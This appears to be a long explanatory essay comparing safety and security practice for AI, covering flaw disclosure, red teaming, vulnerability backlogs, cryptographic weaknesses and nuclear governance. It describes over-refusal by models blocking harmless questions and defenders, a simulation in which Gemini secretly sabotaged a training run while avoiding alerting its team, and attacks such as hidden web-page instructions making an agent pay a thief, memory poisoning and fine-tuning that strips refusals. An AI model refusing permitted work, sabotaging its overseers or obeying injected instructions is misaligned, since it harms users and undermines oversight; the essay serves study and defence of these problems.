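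Both safety engineers and security specialists work on products before and after they enter service. Regulators order safety repairs to aircraft already in service, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical device's cybersecurity before the device goes on sale. The professions differ more clearly in how they treat evidence, publication and blame than in timing.

### When one attack is enough

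If a shutdown valve works in 30,000 tests and then fails once, engineers revise their estimate of its reliability. Cryptographers judge a single failure more harshly. HAWK, a method of signing digital messages to prevent forgery, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened it. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

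A single attack can be strong evidence partly because other people can check it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, is harder to verify. A computer can check a proof of it, but a human expert often still has to decide whether the theorem correctly expresses the claim. Security specialists therefore depend on expert judgement, as reviewers of a safety case do.

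Neither safety engineers' nor security specialists' usual methods suit language models well, because the same request can produce different answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, most people will never see it, but an attacker can use a program to repeat the request until it appears.

The professions may also disagree about whether such an answer matters. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over models that users have tricked into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics say the instructions are too naive to put anyone in danger, which may be true for now. A security specialist may also be right to reply that the refusal was supposed to hold and didn't, and that developers will need refusals that hold once models know how to build a working bomb.

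### Protecting the person who reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots describe their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This "no-blame" waiver doesn't cover crimes, which is where security investigators usually start work.

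Security specialists report other people's mistakes more often than safety engineers do. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair and then publishes. Some makers also pay for reports through programmes called bug bounties. The deadline puts pressure on makers who might otherwise ignore the flaw, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure greatly speeds up repairs.

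These researchers also need protection, because probing someone else's system can break the law. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who search for flaws in good faith. Like the pilot's waiver, this promise is meant to encourage people to report problems by reducing their fear of punishment.

Publication is simpler for safety engineers, because telling every airline that a certain bolt cracks in the cold won't make more bolts crack. But telling everyone how to open a certain lock may lead to more burglaries, so security specialists usually hold back the details of a flaw until a repair is available.

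### Two meanings of red teaming

Red teaming began as a military exercise in which one side, the red team, played the enemy. In security, it means a staged attack that tests an organisation's defences. A red team hired by a hospital might trick a receptionist into revealing a password, use it to reach patients' records and see how long the hospital takes to notice. This would test the hospital's staff and alarms as well as its software.

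In AI, red teaming usually means probing a model for harmful outputs. If the hospital has a chatbot, an AI red team might spend a week trying to make it recommend a lethal dose. This testing is useful because the chatbot could hurt a patient without any intruder. But the team could finish without discovering that the receptionist's password also opens the chatbot's settings. A statement that a product "passed red teaming" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

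Khlaaf argues that AI researchers adopted red teaming and bug bounties without the processes that accompany them in security. Khlaaf attributes this to silos between the communities and to safety and security practitioners seldom writing down their practical knowledge.

A public exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference restored some of that process. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a description of the model's purpose and the problems in scope. They had to support their reports with valid statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes. A hacker normally needs only one working example to show that a server can be broken into, so requiring statistics added a safety engineer's standard of evidence to a security contest.

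### Reporting flaws in AI models

In 2025, Longpre and many of the same colleagues proposed adapting the disclosure process for software flaws to AI. They wanted standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers and a way to send each report to every company it affects. FLARE-AI, a free online reporting tool, is their attempt to build part of this system.

The usual process for disclosing software flaws doesn't transfer neatly to AI models. A program usually has a flaw or doesn't, while a model may misbehave only some of the time. Companies also change their models without showing users a new version number, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a problem after a repair. The same prompt may also work against models from several companies, so it may be unclear who should receive the report.

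Before building the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. They found that the systems differed in almost every respect:

- The number of fields on the form ranged from 7 to 53.
- Three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous.
- Nine allowed public disclosure.
- Eight coordinated with other organisations.

OpenAI had one form for reporting harmful content and another for reporting security vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a phrase that makes ChatGPT give dangerous medical advice might reasonably use either. Google divided prompt-based attacks into four categories, but its vulnerability programme accepted reports of only three.

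Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Similarly, United's warning did not reach TWA.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of all kinds of flaws. Its designers define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and say that safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second. A person filing a report says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. These answers determine which further questions appear. Nobody has to determine whether a particular user meant harm, which a reporter often can't know.

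Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so the tool directs people to the proper authorities instead of taking their reports.

Reporters can then send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies, or download it without sending it. This is a sensible compromise between sharing lessons widely, as aviation does, and telling only those who can make the repair, as security specialists do. Several recipients have agreed to connect their systems to the tool, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

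### What the communities say about themselves

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in 2025, including nine from AI developers, 14 academics and three from companies that run bug bounties. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to act. Security professionals wanted the tool to work with existing catalogues of software flaws. Many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw, and they knew less than software security experts about the organisations that coordinate disclosure.

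This supports the idea that the communities have different habits and contacts. But the interviewers were designing a form rather than comparing professions, and most of the organisations were in North America and Europe. The split between short and detailed forms also has little to do with safety or security, since it is between people who write reports and people who read them.

People who work on AI safety no longer think only about accidents. Qi and colleagues note that an influential 2016 paper on AI safety focused on accidents, but a 2021 paper counted many security problems as part of AI safety. A definition from the security side made AI safety a part of AI security.

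### Separate research money

Funders have sometimes separated safety from security more firmly than researchers have. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a programme it ran with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. As Qi and colleagues point out, the programme excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". NSF announced $10.9 million in awards.

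Under that rule, a team studying why self-driving cars misread road signs could apply for money to study snow on the signs, but apparently not stickers meant to fool the car. The team might have found money to study the stickers elsewhere. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme called GARD for defending AI against deliberate deception.

The exclusion reflects one programme's limits, and a funder may have good reasons to keep a programme narrow. But it makes work that belongs to both fields harder to fund. If a method helped with both snow and stickers, its inventors would have to describe half of it to each funder.

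### More flaws than people can check

Disclosure deadlines work best when flaws are fairly scarce, but AI has made them plentiful. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table gives Anthropic's own counts for 2 November 2026, as collected in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

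| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compares the 217 with the 37,966 and sees "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports the 217. KIberblick, a German trade publication, prefers the 629, which includes repairs by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report.

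Maintainers can only repair flaws that have been reported to them, so it is fairer to compare the 629 repairs with the 5,087 reports, or about one in eight. Most of the backlog was still with Anthropic because its models had produced over 29,000 candidates by October and people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

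The gap between findings and fixes is still widening. The ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, though these dates are approximate because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

A reported flaw may be minor or not a vulnerability at all. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Because so many reports were arriving from all sources, the maintainers have accepted those of low and medium severity only in public since late October, in effect giving up secrecy for minor flaws to save time.

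VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That number, like the death toll from terrorism, reflects the defences already in place, but a safety engineer might take it as a reason to fix the most dangerous flaws first and leave many others alone.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to repair serious flaws and 45 days to repair others, instead of 90. Anthropic reasons that AI can help write repairs, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

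If somebody else has a 5% chance of finding a flaw each month, the flaw has an 86% chance of staying private for three months. If the monthly chance rises to 30%, that falls to 34%, but the flaw still has a 70% chance of staying private for one month.

This is a good reason to hurry, but a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by including a suggested fix where it can and agreeing on a pace before sending many reports to one project. The deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

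### Keeping a mathematical weakness secret

Some flaws can't be repaired in 30 days. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found these separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to switch to the post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

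The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. In July, Anthropic had publicly described its attack on HAWK, which affected no system in use. Treating the cases differently follows ordinary disclosure practice, but giving no date for publishing the details, as the companies did here, is unusual.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and people who run affected systems have to rely on official advice. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the companies confirmed the flaws. Rivals also learn from the confirmation that there is something to find.

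Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, welcomes coordination between AI companies and governments when a discovery threatens systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts caution about publishing a discovery but opposes slowing research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography.

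Her argument is convincing if rivals are working on the same problems. Suppose they are six months behind. If the leading laboratories look for weaknesses now, defenders get six months to start replacing what is broken, but if they wait six months, defenders may get no warning. The argument is weaker if rivals depend on copying the leaders' models or methods, because slowing the leaders' research would then slow the rivals too.

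Her point about containment also implies that secrecy can help only for a limited time. If other laboratories can find the same weaknesses, anyone who has not changed systems by the time they do will be exposed, even if Anthropic and OpenAI publish nothing.

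## When do safety and security measures for AI help or hinder each other?

Keeping a cryptographic weakness secret slows down thieves, but it also stops outside experts from checking how serious the weakness is. Many protective measures have similar side effects. In 2010, Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou distinguished four relations between safety and security, which also occur in an ordinary house. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) applies these relations to industrial control systems.

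| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One works only if the other does | A fire alarm is useless if a burglar has cut its cable |
| Reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A lit path prevents falls and deters burglars |
| Conflict | A measure for one harms the other | Window bars keep burglars out but trap people in a fire |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A non-slip bath mat makes no difference to the safe |

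### Safeguards that need protection

A chatbot's refusals stop people who ask directly and give up when told no, but Qi and colleagues point out that determined users will look for ways around them. Preventing misuse therefore depends on making refusals hard to bypass, which is a security task.

Several of the same researchers had demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). OpenAI let customers train its GPT-3.5 Turbo model further on their own examples. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of the model's refusals. Harmless examples also weakened the refusals, though less, so a customer could damage this safeguard by accident. The model is now old, but any company that lets customers retrain a model still has to check which safeguards the retraining removes.

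AI agents depend on security even more because they can act. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that reads a web page and obeys a hidden instruction in it to transfer money. In another example, someone plants false information in an agent's memory, which later causes the agent to make unsafe decisions. They consider the standard CVSS severity scores insufficient for agents because a weakness in one component can harm a user several steps later.

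Security can depend on safety too. If a company uses an AI model to watch its network for intruders, an accidental error by the model can let one in. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers study how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security.

### Measures that help both

An agent that can read a customer database but not delete anything from it can't wipe the database by mistake, and neither can someone who hijacks the agent. Reliable logs also help with both safety and security. Ghosh and colleagues note that without them it is hard to find out what caused a harmful action or to recover from it safely, whether or not an attacker was involved.

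Help between safety and security measures often goes only one way, so Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues suggest defining reinforcement in one direction before calling it mutual (*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, 2021). In the Triton attack, a safety check for hardware faults exposed the intruders, but keeping intruders out would not make processors fail less often.

The 2025 review found that researchers have hardly analysed such benefits and focus on conflicts. This may be because measures that help everyone are rarely controversial.

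### Locked doors

When the power fails, an electric lock can either release, which engineers call fail-safe, or stay locked, which they call fail-secure. A fail-safe lock helps people escape from a fire, but it also helps a burglar who has cut the power.

Kolb and colleagues use a locked door to compare 14 methods of analysing safety and security together. In one method, based on logic, they write two rules:

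- If there is a fire, the door is open.
- If there is a burglary, the door is closed.

Both rules can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, which is unrealistic. A burglar might also set off the fire alarm to release the lock.

Builders avoid much of the problem by stating the requirements more precisely. People inside must be able to get out, and strangers outside must not be able to get in. A door with a push bar on the inside and a lock on the outside meets both requirements.

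A cockpit door is a harder case because people on both sides may need protection from each other. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that pilots could lock from inside. According to the final report by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, cabin crew on the Airbus A320 used for Germanwings flight 9525 could enter an emergency code on a keypad if they feared that the pilots were unconscious. A buzzer sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.

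A pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to "LOCK", which disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could do this repeatedly. This protected the cockpit against a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. If the locking system lost power, the door unlocked.

The cockpit door's design dealt with unconscious pilots and hijackers, but it relied on any conscious pilot meaning well. On 24 March 2015 the captain left the cockpit, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain left, and somebody then knocked on the door for three and a half minutes. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 144 passengers and six crew.

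BEA recommended no change to the cockpit door, arguing that no system could stop both threats from inside the cockpit and terrorists outside it (Euronews, 2016). It also did not recommend requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, although many European airlines had adopted this rule. Instead, it called for less medical secrecy and for help for pilots who fear losing their licences if they admit to a problem. The co-pilot had a history of depression and had borrowed about €41,000 for training.

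Karanikas mentions the locked cockpit door as a conflict between safety and security. In the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane. But if intent separates security from safety, the crash involved two conflicting security needs, protection against outsiders and protection against an insider. AI companies face a similar difficulty when they restrict access to their models, because they may shut out people who could notice something wrong inside the company.

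### Adversarial training and watermarks

Adversarial training on altered inputs often makes a model less accurate on ordinary ones. Image classifiers partly rely on faint patterns that usually indicate the right answer but are easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on these patterns, which removes some information useful for classifying ordinary images.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues measured the effect on a collection of small photographs. The table shows the share of photographs that their larger model classified correctly.

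| | Ordinary photographs | Altered by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Which model makes fewer mistakes depends on how many photographs attackers alter. If that share is a, ordinary training gives better results overall when:

95.2(1 − a) + 3.5a > 87.3(1 − a) + 45.8a

a < 7.9 / 50.2 ≈ 16%

Few self-driving cars will drive where someone has tampered with 16% of the road signs. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas an attacker will choose the ones that cause crashes. The figures also come from small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how large the trade-off is in today's language models.

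Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material, are useful against careless people but not determined ones. In one method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into new sets of "green" and "red" words before each word is written, and the model chooses green words more often. If a 200-word answer has 140 green words, compared with an average of 100 in ordinary text, the chance of reaching that number by luck is about one in 100 million.

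A student who changes a few words will barely affect the count. Rewriting enough of the answer to reshuffle the colours of half the words will reduce it to about 120, which ordinary text reaches about once in 350 times. A complete paraphrase brings it down to 100, the same as ordinary text. Qi and colleagues note that, in theory, any watermarked text has an unmarked counterpart with the same meaning.

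Watermarks do not themselves make a system less secure, but people may rely on them for the wrong purpose, such as treating a missing watermark as proof that a human wrote something. Qi and colleagues find this confusion in policy, where rules that suit ordinary labelling are also expected to stop people who want to deceive.

### Giving evaluators access

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so developers limit access to the weights. But outside evaluators need close access to the model, and each account or copy created for them gives a thief another target.

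One solution is to let evaluators use a model without giving them the weights. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies.

Secrecy can still limit what the public learns. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewers had seen five passages that the public version omits, and they tried to indicate where their conclusions relied on private evidence. METR also published its original review beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

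Readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a security flaw or something embarrassing. METR partly addresses this in its report on the four companies by stating that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Other evaluators could do the same.

METR still needs the companies' permission for access. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, but an AI company that disliked METR's findings could refuse to take part in its next study.

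### Showing a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help people notice misbehaviour. For example, in the simulation where Gemini secretly sabotaged a training run, its reasoning included the goal of not alerting the team.

But a competitor can train its own model on the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), collected reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models on just 1,000 questions and used it to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen solved 8 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards.

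Copying a model's abilities is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy may lack the original developer's safeguards. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Giving evaluators the raw reasoning and everyone else a summary is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves ordinary users less able to check an answer. A doctor, for instance, might want to know exactly why a model ruled out a diagnosis.

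### Refusals that block defenders

A security specialist who wants to prove that a program has a flaw may ask a model for the same attack code as a criminal would. The model can't easily tell them apart, so a refusal that stops the criminal may also stop the specialist.

Some refusals depend on little more than a suspicious word. Röttger and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless questions in *XSTest* (2023), and Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third. One question, "How do I kill a Python process?", is about stopping a computer program. Newer models may be better at recognising such cases, but a request for working attack code is ambiguous even to a human expert.

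Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than criminals. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with attack code, and ten are criminals while the rest are defenders. If the filter blocks 90% of the criminals and 5% of the defenders, it blocks nine criminals and about 50 defenders. The criminals may then switch to a model with weaker safeguards, but a defender's employer might not allow that.

Developers can reduce this conflict by checking who the user is, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. But a volunteer who maintains an important program alone may then find it harder to get access than a large company would.

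### Urgent patches

Li and Hankin give an example of a security fix that makes a system less safe. They extend an imaginary pipeline from *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, an earlier paper on analysing safety and security together. One local controller runs a pump and another runs a valve. If a sensor detects abnormal pressure, the control centre orders the controllers to stop the pump and close the valve.

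In case an attacker jams the connection to the control centre, the pump's controller can stop the pump itself and signal the valve's controller directly to close the valve. Engineers then patch a vulnerability in the connection between the two controllers, but the patch accidentally blocks the controllers' messages. If an attacker now jams the connection to the control centre, the valve stays open.

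Li and Hankin score each situation by counting the desirable conditions it meets and subtracting the undesirable ones. The patch raises the security score from −3 to −2 and lowers the safety score from 1 to 0. The scores treat every condition as equally important, so they show the direction of each change but not whether the patch was worth applying. Li and Hankin had specified that the patch might block the connection, so the example shows that their program can keep track of a known side effect, which is easier than discovering one.

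AI developers face a similar problem when they retrain a model to stop a new jailbreak. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier safety tests were run on a different model. A hospital that approved the old version must then choose between a model with a known weakness and one it hasn't tested. The developer can sometimes put the fix in a separate filter and leave the model unchanged, though the hospital would still have to check that the filter doesn't block useful answers. It also helps to decide before an emergency which tests to repeat first.

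### When measures seem unrelated

Ghosh and colleagues give a research agent making up figures in a medical report as an example of harm without an attacker. Better security on the developer's computers will not prevent this kind of failure. Separate teams can deal with computer security and made-up figures without consulting each other.

The difficulty is knowing that two problems really are independent. The pipeline patch seemed to have nothing to do with closing the valve. Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees and attack trees assume that their lowest-level events are independent, so the chance of two events happening together is:

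P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If a building has a fire alarm on one day in 1,000 and a burglary on one day in 1,000, and the two are independent, both will happen on the same day about once in a million days. If burglars set off the alarm to open the doors, both will happen on nearly every day with a burglary, which is about 1,000 times as often.

### Finding conflicts with STPA-Sec

Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, sort common conflicts by when they arise in a system's life cycle. They recommend resolving these conflicts through defence in depth, or several layers of protection. If one layer has to be weaker for the sake of safety or security, the others still provide some protection.

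Engineers first have to find the conflicts between safety and security measures. STPA-Sec, a security version of a hazard analysis method, is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, even when no part has broken. Analysts look for commands that could do harm and then ask why somebody or something might give them. In a hospital where an AI agent orders and pays for medicines, these commands could include orders and payments.

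1. **List the losses.** A patient could go without a medicine, or a thief could get the hospital's money.
2. **List the dangerous conditions.** Stocks could fall too low, or a payment could be on its way to an account that does not belong to a supplier.
3. **Draw who controls what.** The pharmacist sets the agent's rules, and the agent sends orders and payments. It gets its information from stock counts and suppliers' web pages.
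4. **Ask how each command could go wrong, and why.** The table does this for the command to order and pay.
5. **Write rules that prevent these cases, and check them against each other.**

| What goes wrong | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't order | The stock count is out of date | Somebody sends the agent false fraud warnings |
| The agent pays when it shouldn't | It misreads an invoice | Hidden text on a web page tells it to pay a thief |
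| The agent orders too late | A supplier's website is slow | Somebody overloads the website |
| The agent keeps ordering | It doesn't notice that the first order went through | Somebody hides the confirmations |

Freezing all payments after a fraud warning would guard against theft, but it would also let an attacker cut off the hospital's medicines by sending false warnings, as the first row shows. A better rule would let the agent keep ordering normal quantities from known suppliers and require the pharmacist to approve any payment to a new account. As with the push bar on the door, a more precise rule removes most of the conflict between safety and security.

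The payment system should enforce this rule, so that the rule holds whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. Analysts still need to know the hospital well. Kolb and colleagues note that a related version of the method is manual and depends on experts, so it can miss whatever the experts overlook.

### Keeping two analyses

Another approach is for the two professions to keep their analyses separate but organise how they work together. Johnson and Kelly's version is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. According to Zhao, they think joint work is difficult partly because the professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy. In their framework, the teams therefore stay fairly independent but synchronise their work by exchanging the right information.

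At the hospital, the safety team might record that its safety case depends on known suppliers being able to deliver during a freeze. The security team would then have to tell the safety team before tightening the freeze. Neither team would need to learn all of the other's methods. The teams would also consult each other about an urgent patch, though they might have only hours to do so.

Li and Hankin cite Eames and Moffett's argument for keeping the safety and security analyses separate. If engineers merge all their requirements into a single conflict-free list, they can no longer see where the conflicts were. A new manager at the hospital might find only the final payment rule and tighten it without realising that it also protects the supply of medicines.

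Safety and security teams that synchronise their work still need a way to settle disagreements. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* observes that trade-offs between the two involve power relations between professionals. If the security department has more authority, it may win even when the safety department has the better argument. The framework therefore works best when someone responsible for both can settle disputes.

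### Do joint methods work?

There is little evidence that joint methods make systems safer or more secure. Kolb and colleagues found that most of the 14 methods they compared had been tried only on small examples, though a few examples were medium-sized, such as an oil pipeline and an electrical grid. Half of the methods combined fault trees with attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent how safety and security interact or a new measure of the trade-off between them.

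*From antagonisms to synergies* reports that by 2025 researchers were publishing much more on the subject and using a wider range of models, but still did not understand the interactions well. The published examples mainly show that engineers can describe a conflict they already know about. A better test would give two groups of engineers the same design with several hidden conflicts. One group would use a joint method and the other would work as usual, and researchers would compare how many conflicts each group found and how long it took.

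Researchers have some initial data on AI agents. Ghosh and colleagues released records of 10,796 runs of a research agent, including attacks with and without defences. Only 400 were ordinary runs with no attack, so the records are much more useful for studying whether defences stop attackers than whether defences interfere with normal work.

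## What can AI governance learn from nuclear safety, security and safeguards?

Nuclear engineers have worked on the overlap between safety and security for decades. Their industry also has a third kind of protection, safeguards, against governments that might turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear system. Its rules for preventing accidents are the easiest part to copy. International inspection is much harder to copy, because nuclear inspectors count material to check that none is missing, and a thief can copy an AI model while leaving the original in place.

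### Accidents, thieves and governments

Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checked that they stay peaceful. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by a group of IAEA advisers, distinguishes three tasks.

| | What it should prevent | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
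| Safety | Accidents | Equipment, nature and human mistakes | A cooling pipe breaks |
| Security | Theft and sabotage | Intruders and insiders | An employee smuggles out plutonium |
| Safeguards | Diversion of material to weapons | The country's own government | A state secretly sends plutonium from a civilian plant to a weapons laboratory |

Safeguards need outside inspectors because a government that wants a bomb may control both the plant's guards and its regulator. The inspectors seal containers and install cameras to show whether the state has moved anything. These measures may also reveal a theft, but a seal is too easy to cut to stop a thief.

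Safety and security overlap more than the table suggests. The 2010 report says that safety evaluations focus on unintended events. A later IAEA glossary describes safety more broadly, as preventing harm from radiation "whatever the cause", and says there is no exact distinction between the two terms. In effect, the glossary defines safety by the direction of harm and security by intent, so a saboteur who releases radiation is a problem for both.

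"Safeguards" is ambiguous too. In US domestic regulation, the word covers both keeping track of nuclear material and physically guarding it, according to the glossary entry *Safeguards*. AI companies use it for almost any protective measure, including filters that block questions about weapons. An "AI safeguards agency" could mean a body that tests filters or one that checks on governments.

### Counting plutonium

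Nuclear safeguards rely heavily on bookkeeping. Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they find:

missing material = (opening stock + received − shipped) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If inspectors find 58 kg, then 2 kg is missing, which is enough to put it in the IAEA's top category for protection against theft. But measurements are never exact, and a 1% error in weighing the 300 kg would be 3 kg, which could hide a real loss or cause a false alarm. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the sums alone, and they also have to check that the state has declared all its material.

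### Three kinds of law

The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by its advisers, recounts how safety and security treaties grew out of different fears. When states founded the agency, they considered safety each country's own business. Then the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across borders. In less than a year, states agreed on a convention on warning each other about accidents and another on sending help. Conventions on the safety of power plants and of nuclear waste followed in the 1990s.

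Nuclear security law was first concerned with theft. A convention that came into force in 1987 required states to protect nuclear material at home, without specifying how. In 2005, after a rise in smuggling and terrorism, states strengthened it with an amendment and adopted a separate convention on nuclear terrorism. The amendment took 11 years to come into force, which is a discouraging precedent for AI, since the technology changes every few months.

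The security treaties also require states to punish certain acts as crimes. The safety conventions have no such requirement, since the threat of punishment cannot stop equipment failures such as a broken pipe.

Governments remain responsible for both safety and security, and the IAEA's standards and guidance are voluntary. The agency has more power over safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the IAEA as a model for AI, describes a bargain in which states accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can refer it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions, though this may take a long time. The council's five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and states without them have long objected to this inequality.

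Even the IAEA has been slow to join safety and security. Five specialist committees work on safety standards and one works on security guidance. In 2009 a task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the two series of publications, but the agency had not merged them by 2023.

### Secrecy and staff at the plant

The 2010 report applies to nuclear plants the usual rule that most safety information should be open and most security information confidential, with exceptions in both directions. For example, an analysis of which combinations of failures would damage a reactor is a safety document, but a saboteur could use it to plan an attack. A report on which prompts get past an AI model's filters presents the same problem.

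Nuclear security staff often come from the police or the army, while most other plant staff are engineers, technicians and operators. Security also involves the government more directly than safety does. The government has intelligence about possible attackers, so it typically sets the design basis threat, which is the threat the plant must withstand. It must also be ready to send forces if a stronger attack comes. An AI company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its models could reasonably ask for similar help.

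Some features of a nuclear plant serve both safety and security. The containment building keeps radiation in and attackers out, and backup equipment forces a saboteur to disable several targets instead of one. Other measures help one but harm the other. Guards may choose a firing position from which stray bullets could hit safety equipment, or electricians may cut the power for maintenance and inadvertently turn off the security cameras. The advisers recommend putting one management chain in charge of both and holding joint exercises. Where a conflict is unavoidable, managers should choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public.

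This last rule is hard to apply. The advisers presume that the acceptable risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the harm, but they also say that it is difficult to apply probabilities to attacks. A manager therefore has to compare a calculated accident risk with a judgement about the risk of attack. Many countries have a single regulator for safety and security, so at least the same people make that judgement. The report contains no figures on whether those countries have better records.

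### Sharing protection with a rival

Nuclear rivals have reason to care about each other's precautions, because an unauthorised launch by one country could kill people in another. In 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding published a study of when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals, comparing cases of cooperation and failed cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes the study in its review of 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI.

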